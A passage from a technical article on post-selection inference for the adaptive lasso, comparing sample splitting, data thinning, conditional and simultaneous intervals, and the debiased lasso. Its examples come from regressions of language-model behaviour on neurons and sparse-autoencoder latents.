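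### Regions for correlated features and for time series

Amann and Schneider (2023), in *Uniform Asymptotics and Confidence Regions Based on the Adaptive Lasso*, extended these results to correlated features, for regressions with no more features than examples. If every feature has the same penalty parameter, their region consists of all coefficient vectors $\hat\beta - \mu m$ with $m$ in the set

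$$M = \{\, m : m_j\,(Cm)_j \le 1 \ \text{ for every feature } j \,\},$$

where $C$ is the limiting correlation matrix. If a researcher makes the set slightly larger, the worst-case coverage tends to one. If they make it slightly smaller, the worst-case coverage tends to zero. For a single feature the set is the interval from −1 to 1, so the region is the estimate plus or minus one threshold.

When two features have correlation $\rho$, the region stretches to $1/\sqrt{1-|\rho|}$ thresholds in each coordinate. An interval for one coefficient must therefore reach about 1.8 thresholds in each direction at a correlation of 0.7, and about 4.5 at 0.95. This is a problem for near-duplicate features, which seem to be common among neurons.

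Their theorem also allows different penalties for different features, including none at all, so someone who cares about one particular neuron could exempt it from the penalty. This works if the neuron is uncorrelated with the others. But with one penalized neighbour at a correlation of 0.7, the exempt neuron's interval still has to extend 0.98 times the selection threshold on each side of the estimate, because the method may wrongly drop the neighbour, and the exempt neuron's coefficient then absorbs part of the neighbour's effect.

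*Beyond the Oracle Property* extends the argument to economic series that drift over time, again with a fixed number of regressors. In its simulations with one regressor, intervals based on the oracle property almost always covered a coefficient of exactly zero. For small nonzero coefficients, their coverage fell sharply, often below 50%, and it recovered only for larger ones. The paper's proposed interval, the estimate plus or minus the selection threshold, had much steadier coverage. Multiplying the penalty by four made the proposed intervals more reliable because it widened them, but it made the oracle-based intervals worse because it set more estimates to zero.

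The same study applied its intervals to monthly forecasts of US unemployment from 13 predictors. Coefficients on four labour-market variables were often small but not zero, the case the oracle theorem handles worst. The adaptive lasso set many of the other coefficients to zero, but their intervals were sometimes wide, especially during economic crises.

An interval of plus or minus one threshold may cover the true effect too rarely in other data. Pötscher and Schneider showed that with fixed features and normal noise, its worst-case coverage approaches 50%. In the one-feature case, adding 1.645 standard errors on each side raises this to 95%.

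### The reply that such coefficients may be rare

A defender of the oracle properties can answer that real coefficients need not fall where coverage is worst. If most relevant features have very strong effects, average coverage could be acceptable even though the worst case is very poor. In the example above, average coverage would be about 89% if nine out of ten relevant features had an effect of 30 standard errors and the tenth had an effect of 4. A minimum-signal condition goes further and excludes the coefficients with poor coverage.

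Pötscher and Schneider considered this reply. They agree that the oracle property holds uniformly if every coefficient is either zero or far larger than $t^2$ standard errors, but they call this restriction "highly artificial". The set of permitted coefficients depends on the sample size and on the penalty the researcher chooses. The restriction also excludes effects that are easy to detect. With a threshold of 3, $t^2$ is 9, so it rules out an effect of 6 standard errors, which the adaptive lasso finds 99.9% of the time.

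This last objection is weaker against intervals from a refit. In the one-feature example, those intervals are already accurate for an effect of 6 standard errors, so the condition would only need to exclude effects between zero and about 5.

The data used for the regression can't confirm the condition that every effect is either zero or well above the selection threshold. A standard 5% test detects an effect of one standard error only 17% of the time, even if the researcher chose the feature in advance. A dataset in which 35 features have strong effects and the rest have none therefore looks almost the same as one in which a few of the rest have weak effects. The data can sometimes refute the condition, for instance if many estimates lie just above the threshold. But finding no such estimates doesn't establish that the remaining coefficients are exactly zero, so reporting them as zero is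 an assumption.

A larger second sample could show that the coefficients were well separated at the original sample size. The researcher would then presumably compute the intervals from the larger sample and face the same question about smaller coefficients. Prior knowledge about the mechanism could justify the condition without more data, but researchers usually search hundreds of thousands of neurons because they lack that knowledge.

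None of this makes the adaptive lasso a bad method for selection or prediction. Pötscher and Schneider say their results should "not be read as a condemnation" of it, but as a warning that its distribution is complicated.

### Why more candidates make the problem worse

Most of these negative results assume a fixed number of features, but they still apply when the number grows, as in the theorems behind the previous section's defence. A uniform guarantee for many unknown coefficients has to cover the case in which all but one of them are known, so adding unknowns cannot raise the worst-case coverage. Pötscher notes that the theorem about wide intervals holds for single coefficients, even when the model contains infinitely many other unknown quantities.

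Pötscher and Schneider (2011), in *Distributional Results for Thresholding Estimators in High-Dimensional Gaussian Regression Models*, let the number of parameters grow with the sample size. They derived exact distributions and uniform rates for an adaptive-lasso-type rule, including when the researcher has to estimate the noise variance.

More candidate features also require a higher threshold, which is about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ standard errors when the features are uncorrelated, as discussed in the previous section. The next table uses that threshold in the one-feature formulas. Worst-case coverage is for the interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the adaptive lasso estimate, even when the estimate is zero. The last column gives the effect at which shrinkage falls to half a standard error, where coverage is roughly 91% or 92%.

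| Candidates | Threshold | Worst-case coverage | Honest 95% half-width | Effect with shrinkage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 42% | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.9% | 5.4 | 28 |
| 32,768 | 4.56 | 0.5% | 6.2 | 42 |
| 348,160 | 5.05 | 0.1% | 6.7 | 51 |

The logarithm helps the defence less with intervals than it did with selection. Going from 10 to 348,160 candidates multiplies the threshold by only 2.4. But shrinkage depends on the square of the threshold, so the effect in the last column grows by a factor of 5.5. With 2,000 examples, 51 standard errors is a coefficient of 1.14 noise standard deviations, about six times the 0.19 that was enough to find all 35 relevant features with 99% probability.

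Here too, refitting reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. With a threshold of 5.05 standard errors, a refitted interval for a selected feature contains no effect smaller than 3.09 standard errors in absolute value, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors around an estimate of zero contains none larger than 1.96. Coverage is therefore exactly zero for effects between 1.96 and 3.09 standard errors in absolute value.

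The positive results apply less broadly than the negative ones. Amann and Schneider's confidence regions require at least as many examples as features, and *Beyond the Oracle Property* leaves regressions with many features to future work. Neither provides an honest interval for a regression on 348,160 neurons and 2,000 examples.

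## Intervals that account for the selection

The negative results in the previous section concern full-model coefficients, including those of features that the method drops. Some statisticians pursue an easier goal, a valid interval for only the features that researchers select using the data. The target is usually the submodel coefficient. Such intervals exist, and some need only weak assumptions. But they have to account for the selection, which a least-squares refit on the same data does not do.

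### Why selected effects look too large

Suppose again that the features are uncorrelated and that a method selects a feature when its least-squares estimate is more than 3 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 1 standard error, the refitted 95% interval for a selected feature never contains the true effect. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it lies entirely above 1.04 standard errors if the estimate is positive and entirely below −1.04 if it is negative.

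The table shows results for other effects, all in standard errors. The last two columns include only the samples in which the method selects the feature, whereas the coverage figures in the previous section also included samples in which it missed the effect, counted as failures.

| True effect | Probability of selection | Average estimate if selected | Coverage if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.4 | 0% |
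| 2 | 15.9% | 3.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 3.8 | 95% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 4.3 | 97% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 6.0 | 95% |

A weak effect is selected only when noise pushes its estimate past the threshold, so the selected estimates are too large on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. The bias is very small for an effect of 6, because almost every estimate of that effect passes the threshold.

A larger search needs a higher threshold, so it inflates the estimates of larger effects. An ordinary test of one neuron chosen in advance would detect an effect of 3 standard errors 85% of the time. If 1,000 of 348,160 neurons had effects of that size, a search with a threshold of 5.05 standard errors would select about 20 of them. Their estimates would average 5.4 standard errors, and all 20 refitted intervals would exclude the true effect.

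### Sample splitting

The simplest remedy is to select features on one part of the data and compute the intervals on the rest. A researcher could run the lasso on half of the questions, then regress the behaviour score on only the selected neurons in the other half. The second half had no influence on the selection, so an ordinary 95% interval computed from it has 95% coverage for the submodel coefficient, conditional on the selected neurons.

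Splitting requires independent examples, with enough in the inference half for ordinary large-sample theory to hold. It doesn't require normal errors or a known noise variance. The linear formula can also be wrong, as long as the researcher uses robust standard errors. Splitting works the same way with logistic regression and the adaptive lasso. The adaptive lasso's initial estimates, weights and final fit all come from the selection half, so it doesn't matter how they depend on the scores there. In the H-Neurons data, both rows from a response would have to go into the same half.

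The main drawback of splitting the data is lower precision, since an interval from half the data is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times as wide as one from all of it. Selection also gets worse. With 1,000 examples for selection instead of 2,000, the coefficients must be 0.27 noise standard deviations, up from 0.19, to give a 99% chance of finding all 35 relevant neurons. The neurons would then have to explain 72% of the variance in the behaviour score, up from 56%.

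Splitting can also fail for rare features. If an SAE latent is active on one example in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it is never active in an inference half of 1,000 examples, in which case its coefficient can't be estimated. Different random splits can also lead to different neurons being selected, so two researchers with the same data may estimate different coefficients.

These drawbacks are probably less serious in interpretability than in a clinical trial. A researcher can often run the model on new questions, so the inference sample can be larger than the selection sample. Once 35 neurons have been selected, a regression on a few thousand fresh examples is a standard problem with many more examples than features.

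### Data thinning and fission

Data thinning divides the information in each score instead of dividing the examples. Suppose the score $y_i$ is normal with known variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher chooses a fraction $\epsilon$ of the information to spend on selection, draws random noise $\zeta_i$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, and computes

$$y_i^{\text{sel}} = \epsilon y_i + \zeta_i, \qquad y_i^{\text{inf}} = (1-\epsilon)y_i - \zeta_i .$$

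The two parts have covariance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 - \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 = 0$ and are jointly normal, so they are independent. The researcher selects features using $y^{\text{sel}}$, divides $y^{\text{inf}}$ by $1-\epsilon$ to restore its scale, and uses the rescaled scores to compute ordinary intervals for the submodel coefficients. These are $1/\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$ times as wide as intervals from the full scores, the same widening as with splitting. But every example stays in both parts, so a rare latent still has its active examples when the researcher computes the interval. The adaptive lasso again needs no special treatment if all its steps use $y^{\text{sel}}$.

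This procedure requires much stronger assumptions than splitting. If the researcher uses the wrong variance $v$, the two parts have covariance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(\sigma^2 - v)$ and are no longer independent. A more basic problem is that scores such as the log-probability of a given answer have no random noise for the procedure to divide, because the model gives the same log-probability every time it sees the same question. The randomness comes from the choice of questions, which splitting can handle.

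Neufeld and colleagues, in their April 2026 review, show what can happen when the assumptions fail. They divided 1,000 blood cells of a single type into two clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters, expecting almost none. Thinning gave more accurate p-values than reusing the data, but they were still too small, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distribution. They also caution that the cells may not have been completely homogeneous.

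Yes-or-no labels cannot be thinned. *Data fission*, a more general method, allows the two parts to be dependent and bases the interval on the distribution of one given the other. For example, a researcher could flip each label with probability 0.2, select neurons using the flipped labels, and analyse the original labels given the flipped ones. By Bayes' rule, a flipped label of 1 adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the log-odds that the original was 1, and a flipped label of 0 subtracts the same amount. If a logistic formula in the selected neurons is correct, the researcher can include this known shift in the regression. If the formula is only an approximation, the regression may no longer estimate the submodel coefficients of the original problem.

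### Score thinning for penalised regression

The method in *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) does not require normal data. It adds noise to the regression criterion and relies on the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the coefficients, which statisticians call the score (unrelated to the behaviour score). In large samples, this gradient determines both which features the lasso selects and whether an ordinary interval covers its target. The gradient is an average over many examples, so it is approximately normal even when the data are not.

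The researcher draws one noise vector $W$ with the same estimated covariance as the gradient, and picks a constant $\gamma$ (unrelated to the exponent in the adaptive lasso). To select features, they add $\gamma W^{\top}\theta/\sqrt n$ to the lasso criterion, where $\theta$ is the vector of coefficients. They then refit only the selected features, minimizing the original unpenalized loss minus $W^{\top}\theta/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. If $Z$ is the original gradient, selection depends on $Z + \gamma W$ and the refit on $Z - W/\gamma$, which have covariance zero by the same cancellation as before. With $\gamma = 1$, the intervals are $\sqrt2$ times as wide as naive ones. With $\gamma = 2$, they are 1.12 times as wide, but selection is as noisy as if the researcher had used a fifth of the examples.

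The method works for logistic regression and requires independent examples. Its coverage theorem also requires the number of candidate features to stay fixed as the sample grows, and the covariance matrix of the gradient to be invertible. For 348,160 neurons, that matrix has about 121 billion entries, and it can't be estimated well from 2,000 examples. A researcher would first have to reduce the number of candidates using other data.

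The theorem also takes the penalty as given, so it does not directly cover adaptive weights. An extension seems plausible if the researcher computes the initial estimates from the same noisy criterion, because the weights would then depend on the data mainly through $Z + \gamma W$. Weights computed from the original data would reuse information that the method reserves for the intervals.

### Conditioning on what the lasso selected

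Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, use all the data for both selection and intervals. They ask how the refitted estimate is distributed among the datasets in which the lasso would have made the same selection. For normal errors with known variance, fixed features and a penalty set in advance, they can answer exactly:

1. The lasso selects a set $M$ with signs $s$ when every selected coefficient has the right sign and no other feature has a large enough covariance with the residual to enter. For a given $M$ and $s$, these conditions are linear inequalities in the scores, so the score vectors that lead to this selection form a polyhedron, $\{y : Ay \le b\}$.
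2. The refitted coefficient is a weighted sum of the scores, $\eta^{\top}y$. The rest of $y$ can be written as a part that is independent of this sum, and the method holds that part at its observed value.
3. As $\eta^{\top}y$ varies, $y$ moves along a straight line, which crosses the polyhedron in a single segment. Given the selection, the estimate is therefore a normal variable truncated to a known range.
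4. The 95% interval contains every true value for which the observed estimate lies between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that truncated distribution.

Lee and colleagues also show that, with conditional coverage, at most 5% of the intervals reported for selected features miss their targets on average. There can be more candidate features than examples, but the noise variance is then hard to estimate. Under a further condition, overestimating the variance makes the intervals conservative.

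The one-feature example shows how the correction works. Suppose the estimate is 3.2 and the method selected the feature because the estimate's absolute value exceeded 3. This is the selection rule for both the ordinary and the adaptive lasso when features are uncorrelated and the adaptive weights come from least squares. The naive interval runs from 1.24 to 5.16. For the conditional interval, the lower limit is the value $\theta$ that satisfies

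$$P_\theta\big(x \ge 3.2 \,\big|\, |x| > 3\big) = 0.025 .$$

The solution is $\theta = -0.44$. With that true effect, 0.55% of estimates pass the threshold and 0.0137% are at least 3.2, which is 2.5% of those that pass. The same calculation for the other tail gives an upper limit of 4.66.

The conditional interval contains zero, although the estimate looks strong. Of the null features whose estimates pass the threshold, 51% have an estimate of at least 3.2 in absolute value, so an estimate of this size is very weak evidence against the null after selection.

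| Estimate | Naive interval | Given selection | Given selection and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.24 to 5.16 | −0.44 to 4.66 | −15.3 to 4.66 |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.25 to 5.93 | 0.07 to 5.93 |
| 6 | 4.04 to 7.96 | 3.96 to 7.96 | 3.96 to 7.96 |

The correction almost disappears for an estimate of 6. This is a clear advantage over splitting, which widens every interval by the same factor. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in data on diabetes patients, where the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, their intervals were nearly the same as the naive ones, while intervals from a half split were 1.41 times as wide. One of the four variables was significant by its naive interval but not after any valid correction.

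### Intervals with infinite expected length

The last column of the table shows that the interval can become extremely wide if the method also conditions on the estimate being positive. For an estimate of 3.02, the lower limit is about −181. An estimate just above the threshold of 3 could have come from almost any negative true effect, because when the true effect is far below the threshold, the estimates that pass it are usually just above it.

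*On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the expected length of the interval is always infinite when the method conditions on the signs. The length grows like one over the distance between the estimate and the edge of its range, and estimates near the edge are common enough to make the average infinite. Most intervals can still be short, but the 99th percentile of length is roughly ten times the 90th.

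Conditioning on the selected set alone can give a finite expected length, as it does in the one-feature example. In simulations, Kivaranovic and Leeb found that the expected length was usually still infinite, except when the lasso excluded almost all features, or when it excluded almost none and there were no more features than examples. The H-Neurons regression excluded nearly all its features, so it might belong to the first exception. However, the calculation then has to cover every possible pattern of signs, and 35 neurons have $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion. Lee and colleagues suggest conditioning on the signs as well to avoid this computation, but that makes the expected length infinite again.

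Adding randomness to the selection solves the length problem. In *data carving*, a researcher selects features on part of the data but uses all of it for the intervals, conditioning on the selection. In randomised conditional inference, the researcher selects on scores with added noise and uses the original scores for the intervals. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals with conditional coverage*, proved that carving with a fraction $\delta$ of the data for selection gives intervals less than $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ times the usual width. Splitting with the same $\delta$ always gives intervals of exactly that width. With 80% of the data used for selection, for example, a split interval is 2.24 times as wide as usual, and a carved one is always narrower. For added noise of variance $\tau^2$, the bound is $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$.

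Neufeld and colleagues used simulations with 200 examples and 20 features to compare most of these approaches on regression trees, which divide examples into groups with similar scores. Every corrected method had its stated 90% coverage. Conditioning without added noise selected the best groups but produced extremely wide intervals when the signal was weak. For selections of similar quality, the randomised version gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning. Still, the review doesn't recommend one method for all problems, because the conditional methods need a new derivation for each selection procedure, while splitting and thinning work with standard software.

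### Conditional intervals for the adaptive lasso

If the adaptive weights are fixed, the method of Lee and colleagues applies after rescaling the features. A researcher can fix the weights by computing the initial estimates from separate examples. When the weights come from the same scores as the final fit, the selection conditions are not linear, and the set of score vectors that lead to a given selection is generally not a polyhedron.

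But the problem may still be tractable. With $\gamma = 1$ and least-squares initial estimates, each initial estimate is a linear function of $\eta^{\top}y$ along the line in step 3, so each weight is one over the absolute value of a linear function. The selection conditions then compare ratios of polynomials. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this class of problem. The software runs the selection code along the line, records the range over which each comparison keeps its outcome, and combines the ranges into the truncation region needed for an exact test. The same region also determines an interval.

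The software's tests covered the ordinary lasso and two other selection methods, but not the adaptive lasso. An exponent such as $\gamma = 0.5$ would not fit the framework, because it introduces square roots. Exactness also depends on normal errors with a known covariance, which are hard to justify for activations and behaviour scores.

### Simultaneous intervals for every submodel

Berk and colleagues take the most cautious approach. They replace 1.96 with a larger constant $K$, chosen so that with 95% probability the intervals for all coefficients in all possible submodels cover their targets at the same time. Because the guarantee covers every submodel, a researcher can select features in any way, including with an unmodified adaptive lasso or through unrecorded decisions such as dropping a neuron because its coefficient looked odd.

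The method requires normal errors with equal variance, fixed features, and an independent estimate of the variance. It doesn't require the linear model to be correct, and it allows more features than examples. It was developed for continuous outcomes, as *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) points out, so it does not directly apply to yes-or-no labels.

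The width depends heavily on the correlations among features. With few predictors, the increase can be modest. In the diabetes data, the simultaneous intervals were 1.36 times as wide as naive ones and slightly narrower than those from a half split. In general, $K$ grows at a rate between $\sqrt{\log p}$ and $\sqrt p$. For 1,000 uncorrelated features it is 4.05, about twice the usual 1.96. For the least favourable correlations, *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a limiting rate of $0.866\sqrt p$, or about 27 for 1,000 features.

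The same paper notes that $K$ can be much smaller if the researcher considers only small submodels. This helps less in a search over neurons, because there are about $10^{154}$ ways to choose 35 of 348,160 neurons. A Bonferroni correction for every coefficient in all of these submodels gives $K \approx 27$, which makes the intervals about 14 times as wide as usual. The true constant could be lower, since many submodels overlap, but Berk and colleagues could compute it accurately by simulation only for about 20 features.

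Some of this width protects against selection methods that the researcher would never use. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) reduces the width by fixing the selection method in advance and requiring that method to be stable. The constant then depends on the chosen method instead of on all possible methods.

Even very wide simultaneous intervals do not guarantee conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one true effect of 4 among many null candidates and computed Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the candidate with the largest measurement. Overall coverage was 98.3%, but it fell to 81.1% when the selection was wrong, meaning that the largest measurement belonged to a null candidate.

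### Tuning the penalty

Most of these guarantees assume that the researcher fixes the penalty without looking at the scores. But researchers often choose it by cross-validation, and in the H-Neurons study the choice also depended on how well the model answered questions with the selected neurons suppressed.

Sample splitting can accommodate both, provided that all the tuning happens outside the inference half. For the H-Neurons procedure, this means testing the suppressed model on questions that the researcher won't use for the intervals. Otherwise, the inference half influences the selection.

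With data thinning, cross-validation is harmless if it uses only $y^{\text{sel}}$. Tuning by an intervention is riskier because the edited model's answers are likely to resemble its original answers to the same questions, and the researcher has added no noise to hide that information. Tuning on separate questions would again solve the problem. With score thinning, ordinary cross-validation on the original data would break the independence that the intervals rely on.

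Conditional inference has to include the tuning in the selection event. If the researcher picks the penalty by squared prediction error in cross-validation, the conditions that define this event become quadratic. Katsuoka and colleagues handle a lasso tuned by cross-validated $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains on held-out folds. With three folds, this leads to inequalities of degree twelve. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) includes cross-validation in exact tests for a nonlinear method, but its procedure evaluates each feature alongside every subset of the others, which is impractical for thousands of neurons.

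Tuning by an intervention is much harder to account for. A researcher would need to know which penalty the search would have chosen if the scores had been different. Each alternative set of scores could make the lasso select different neurons, and the researcher would have to suppress those neurons in the model and measure the result. Simultaneous intervals avoid this problem because they remain valid for any choice of penalty, but they are as wide as calculated above.

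### HypotheSAEs: selecting latents and testing them on new texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use sample splitting with SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, is designed to find properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. The statistical problem is similar to that of explaining a language model's behaviour, though the goal is different.

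They train an SAE with roughly a thousand latents on text embeddings, vectors that summarise the content of each text. They then fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from the latents, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 coefficients are nonzero. For each selected latent, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and proposes a description such as "asks a question directly to the reader". They generate three descriptions per latent and keep the one that best separates the strongly activating texts from the weakly activating ones.

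The test uses held-out texts, which played no part in these steps. GPT-4o-mini marks whether each description applies to each held-out text, and a joint regression relates the outcome to its marks for all 20 descriptions. Movva and colleagues count a description as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold (0.05 divided by 20). The table shows the sample sizes and the results.

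| Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out | Significant, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 |
| Restaurant rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 |
| Party of a speaker in Congress | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 |

In total, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. This is good evidence that most of the selected descriptions predict the outcome in new texts. The congressional result needs more caution. Speeches by the same legislator are probably not independent, and the legislator's party is usually the same in all of them, so standard errors that treat the speeches as independent observations could be too small.

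The regression tests a submodel coefficient. Its regressor is the written description, which may differ from the latent the lasso selected. Movva and colleagues generated 100 descriptions for the congressional speeches. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after controlling for phrases from an earlier study.

They report significance and differences in average outcome, but the held-out regression could just as easily supply confidence intervals. To cover all 20 coefficients together with 95% probability, the researcher would use about 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Replacing the lasso with the adaptive lasso wouldn't change this calculation. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), a follow-up that accounts for other variables during selection, notes that the selection step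 can use any statistical model.

The same design would suit a study of neurons, with activations in place of written descriptions, but its intervals would describe only the neurons that happened to be selected in the selection half. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead combines SAE latents with tests designed for a very large number of hypotheses, so researchers don't have to narrow the list to a few latents first.

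## Intervals and error rates computed for every candidate feature

Most of the methods in the previous section give intervals for submodel coefficients, which change whenever the selection changes. Other statisticians ignore the selected set. They estimate the full-model coefficient of every candidate feature, including those the lasso drops, and compute an interval for each. A related group computes no intervals and tries only to limit the number or share of false selections.

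### The debiased lasso

Zhang and Zhang proposed the *debiased lasso*, and two groups soon developed it further: van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, and Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*. The method adds a correction to the lasso estimate $\hat\beta$:

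$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \frac1n M X^{\top}(y - X\hat\beta).$$

The vector $X^{\top}(y-X\hat\beta)/n$ contains the covariance of each feature with the lasso's residuals, and $M$ is an approximate inverse of the sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma = X^{\top}X/n$.

With uncorrelated features, $M$ is the identity matrix and the correction undoes the shrinkage. In the first lasso example, the estimates were 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The residuals have covariances of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 with the three features, and adding these to the estimates gives back the least-squares coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1. The corrected estimate has no exact zeros, so it doesn't select features.

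With correlated features, the correction also has to separate each feature from the others. Van de Geer and colleagues do this by running another lasso for each feature $j$, which predicts $x_j$ from all the other features. If $z_j$ is what this second lasso leaves unexplained, the corrected coefficient is

$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{z_j^{\top}(y - X\hat\beta)}{z_j^{\top}x_j}.$$

Least squares also estimates each coefficient in a multiple regression using only the part of its feature that the other features can't predict. When $p$ exceeds $n$, the other features can usually predict $x_j$ perfectly in the sample, so that part is zero. The penalty in the second lasso prevents this but leaves a small correlation between $z_j$ and the other features.

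### Why weak effects no longer spoil the interval

Substituting $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$ into the correction formula splits the error into two parts:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat b - \beta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}MX^{\top}\varepsilon + \sqrt n\,(M\hat\Sigma - I)(\beta - \hat\beta).$$

If the noise is normal, the first part is exactly normal given the features, and the researcher can compute its variance after estimating the noise level. The second part is bias, which is the product of the error from inverting the covariance matrix only approximately and the error in the lasso estimate.

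Javanmard and Montanari choose $M$ with this split in mind. For each feature, they minimise the variance of the normal part while keeping every entry of $M\hat\Sigma - I$ below a limit of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The lasso's total absolute error, summed over all coefficients, is typically of order $s\sqrt{\log p/n}$. Multiplying the two and scaling by $\sqrt n$ gives a bias of order

$$\frac{s\log p}{\sqrt n},$$

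compared with a normal part whose size stays roughly constant. When this ratio is small, an ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side has coverage close to 95%.

This argument doesn't require the lasso to find the right features. Suppose it misses a relevant feature with a small coefficient. An ordinary refit adds half of the missing effect to the estimate for a neighbour whose correlation with that feature is 0.5. The debiased lasso adds only the fraction given by the corresponding entry of $M\hat\Sigma - I$. For 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons, that fraction is at most about 0.08 if the constant in the limit is 1. The missed feature also gets its own interval, centred on an estimate that can be nonzero.

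The guarantee is therefore uniform over all coefficient vectors with at most $s$ nonzero entries, however small those entries are. Van de Geer and colleagues say that their intervals are honest and avoid the problems that Pötscher and Leeb found with penalised estimators. Pötscher's theorem about wide intervals doesn't apply here, because it concerns estimators that set null coefficients to zero.

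The adaptive lasso could supply the first estimate, since the argument only requires that estimate to have a small total error. The interval's validity would then not depend on the adaptive lasso's oracle properties.

The debiased lasso adjusts a neuron's coefficient for every other candidate, whereas an oracle would adjust only for the other relevant neurons. The extra adjustments can widen the interval. If a null neuron has a correlation of 0.95 with the neuron of interest, adjusting for it makes the interval about 3.2 times as wide. This is reasonable, since the two neurons are hard to distinguish in the data, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. The theorems also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance matrix stays above a positive constant, which excludes exact duplicates.

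Van de Geer and colleagues also assume that each feature depends directly on only a few others once the rest are known. Javanmard and Montanari avoid this assumption in the linear model. For yes-or-no scores, van de Geer and colleagues extend the correction to logistic regression, where the assumption is stricter. At $n = 2{,}000$, each neuron would have to depend directly on far fewer than about 12 others.

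### How few relevant features the method allows

The ratio $\sqrt n/\log p$ is about 3.5 when $n = 2{,}000$ and $p = 348{,}160$, and the number of relevant features, $s$, has to be much smaller than that. The table shows $s\log p/\sqrt n$, which should be close to zero, for 348,160 candidates.

| Relevant features | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 | n = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
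| 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 35 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Even nine relevant neurons are too many for the theorem to apply at the size of the H-Neurons study. With 35 relevant neurons, the ratio is still 1 at 200,000 examples.

This limit is much stricter than the one for estimation. The lasso can estimate the coefficients accurately if $s$ is well below $n/\log p$, which is 157 here. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), includes among the field's general lessons that good estimation doesn't guarantee valid measures of uncertainty.

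The ratio is a worst-case order of magnitude, though, so a value above 1 doesn't prove that the intervals fail. Suppose the lasso shrinks or misses 35 relevant coefficients, leaving an error of 5 standard errors in each, and 8% of each error leaks into the coefficient of interest. If all the leaks have the same sign, the bias is 14 standard errors. If their signs are random, the typical bias is about 2.4. The 8% is also the upper limit for a leak, and most would be smaller.

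A simulation in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) supports this more optimistic reading. It repeated part of Javanmard and Montanari's study with 1,000 examples, 600 features, and either 10 or 30 relevant features. The ratio was about 2 with 10 relevant features and 6 with 30, yet the 95% intervals covered between 94.5% and 98.5% of the nonzero coefficients. The weakest coefficients were 0.1, or about 2.5 standard errors, and the intervals covered 98.5% of them with 10 relevant features and 96% with 30. With a selection threshold of 3 standard errors, intervals around the adaptive lasso estimate have coverage below 30% for coefficients of that size.

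But this was an easy problem, because there were more examples than features, and each feature had a correlation of only 0.1 with ten others and none with the rest. Smith drew the noise just 20 times per setting. Smith also analysed a dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene-expression levels, which is closer in shape to a regression on neurons. The true coefficients for that dataset are unknown, so the analysis can't measure coverage.

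Could a better method avoid the sparsity limit? Cai and Guo (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved that it mostly can't. Consider any 95% interval for one coefficient that is valid for all coefficient vectors with up to $k$ nonzero entries. Its expected length in the worst case must be at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + k\,\frac{\log p}{n}.$$

They also constructed an interval that achieves this length. Up to constants that the theorem doesn't specify, its length is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ multiplied by $1 + k\log p/\sqrt n$, which is 11 for $k = 35$ at $n = 2{,}000$.

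The researcher also has to choose $k$ in advance. Cai and Guo show that once $k$ is well above $\sqrt n/\log p$, no interval can be valid for up to $k = 35$ relevant neurons and also become short when there are only three. An interval valid for up to 35 must be long even at many much sparser coefficient vectors, because the bias of the estimate can't be determined from the data accurately enough to justify shortening the interval. A short interval therefore depends on an assumption about the number of relevant neurons that can't be checked with the same data.

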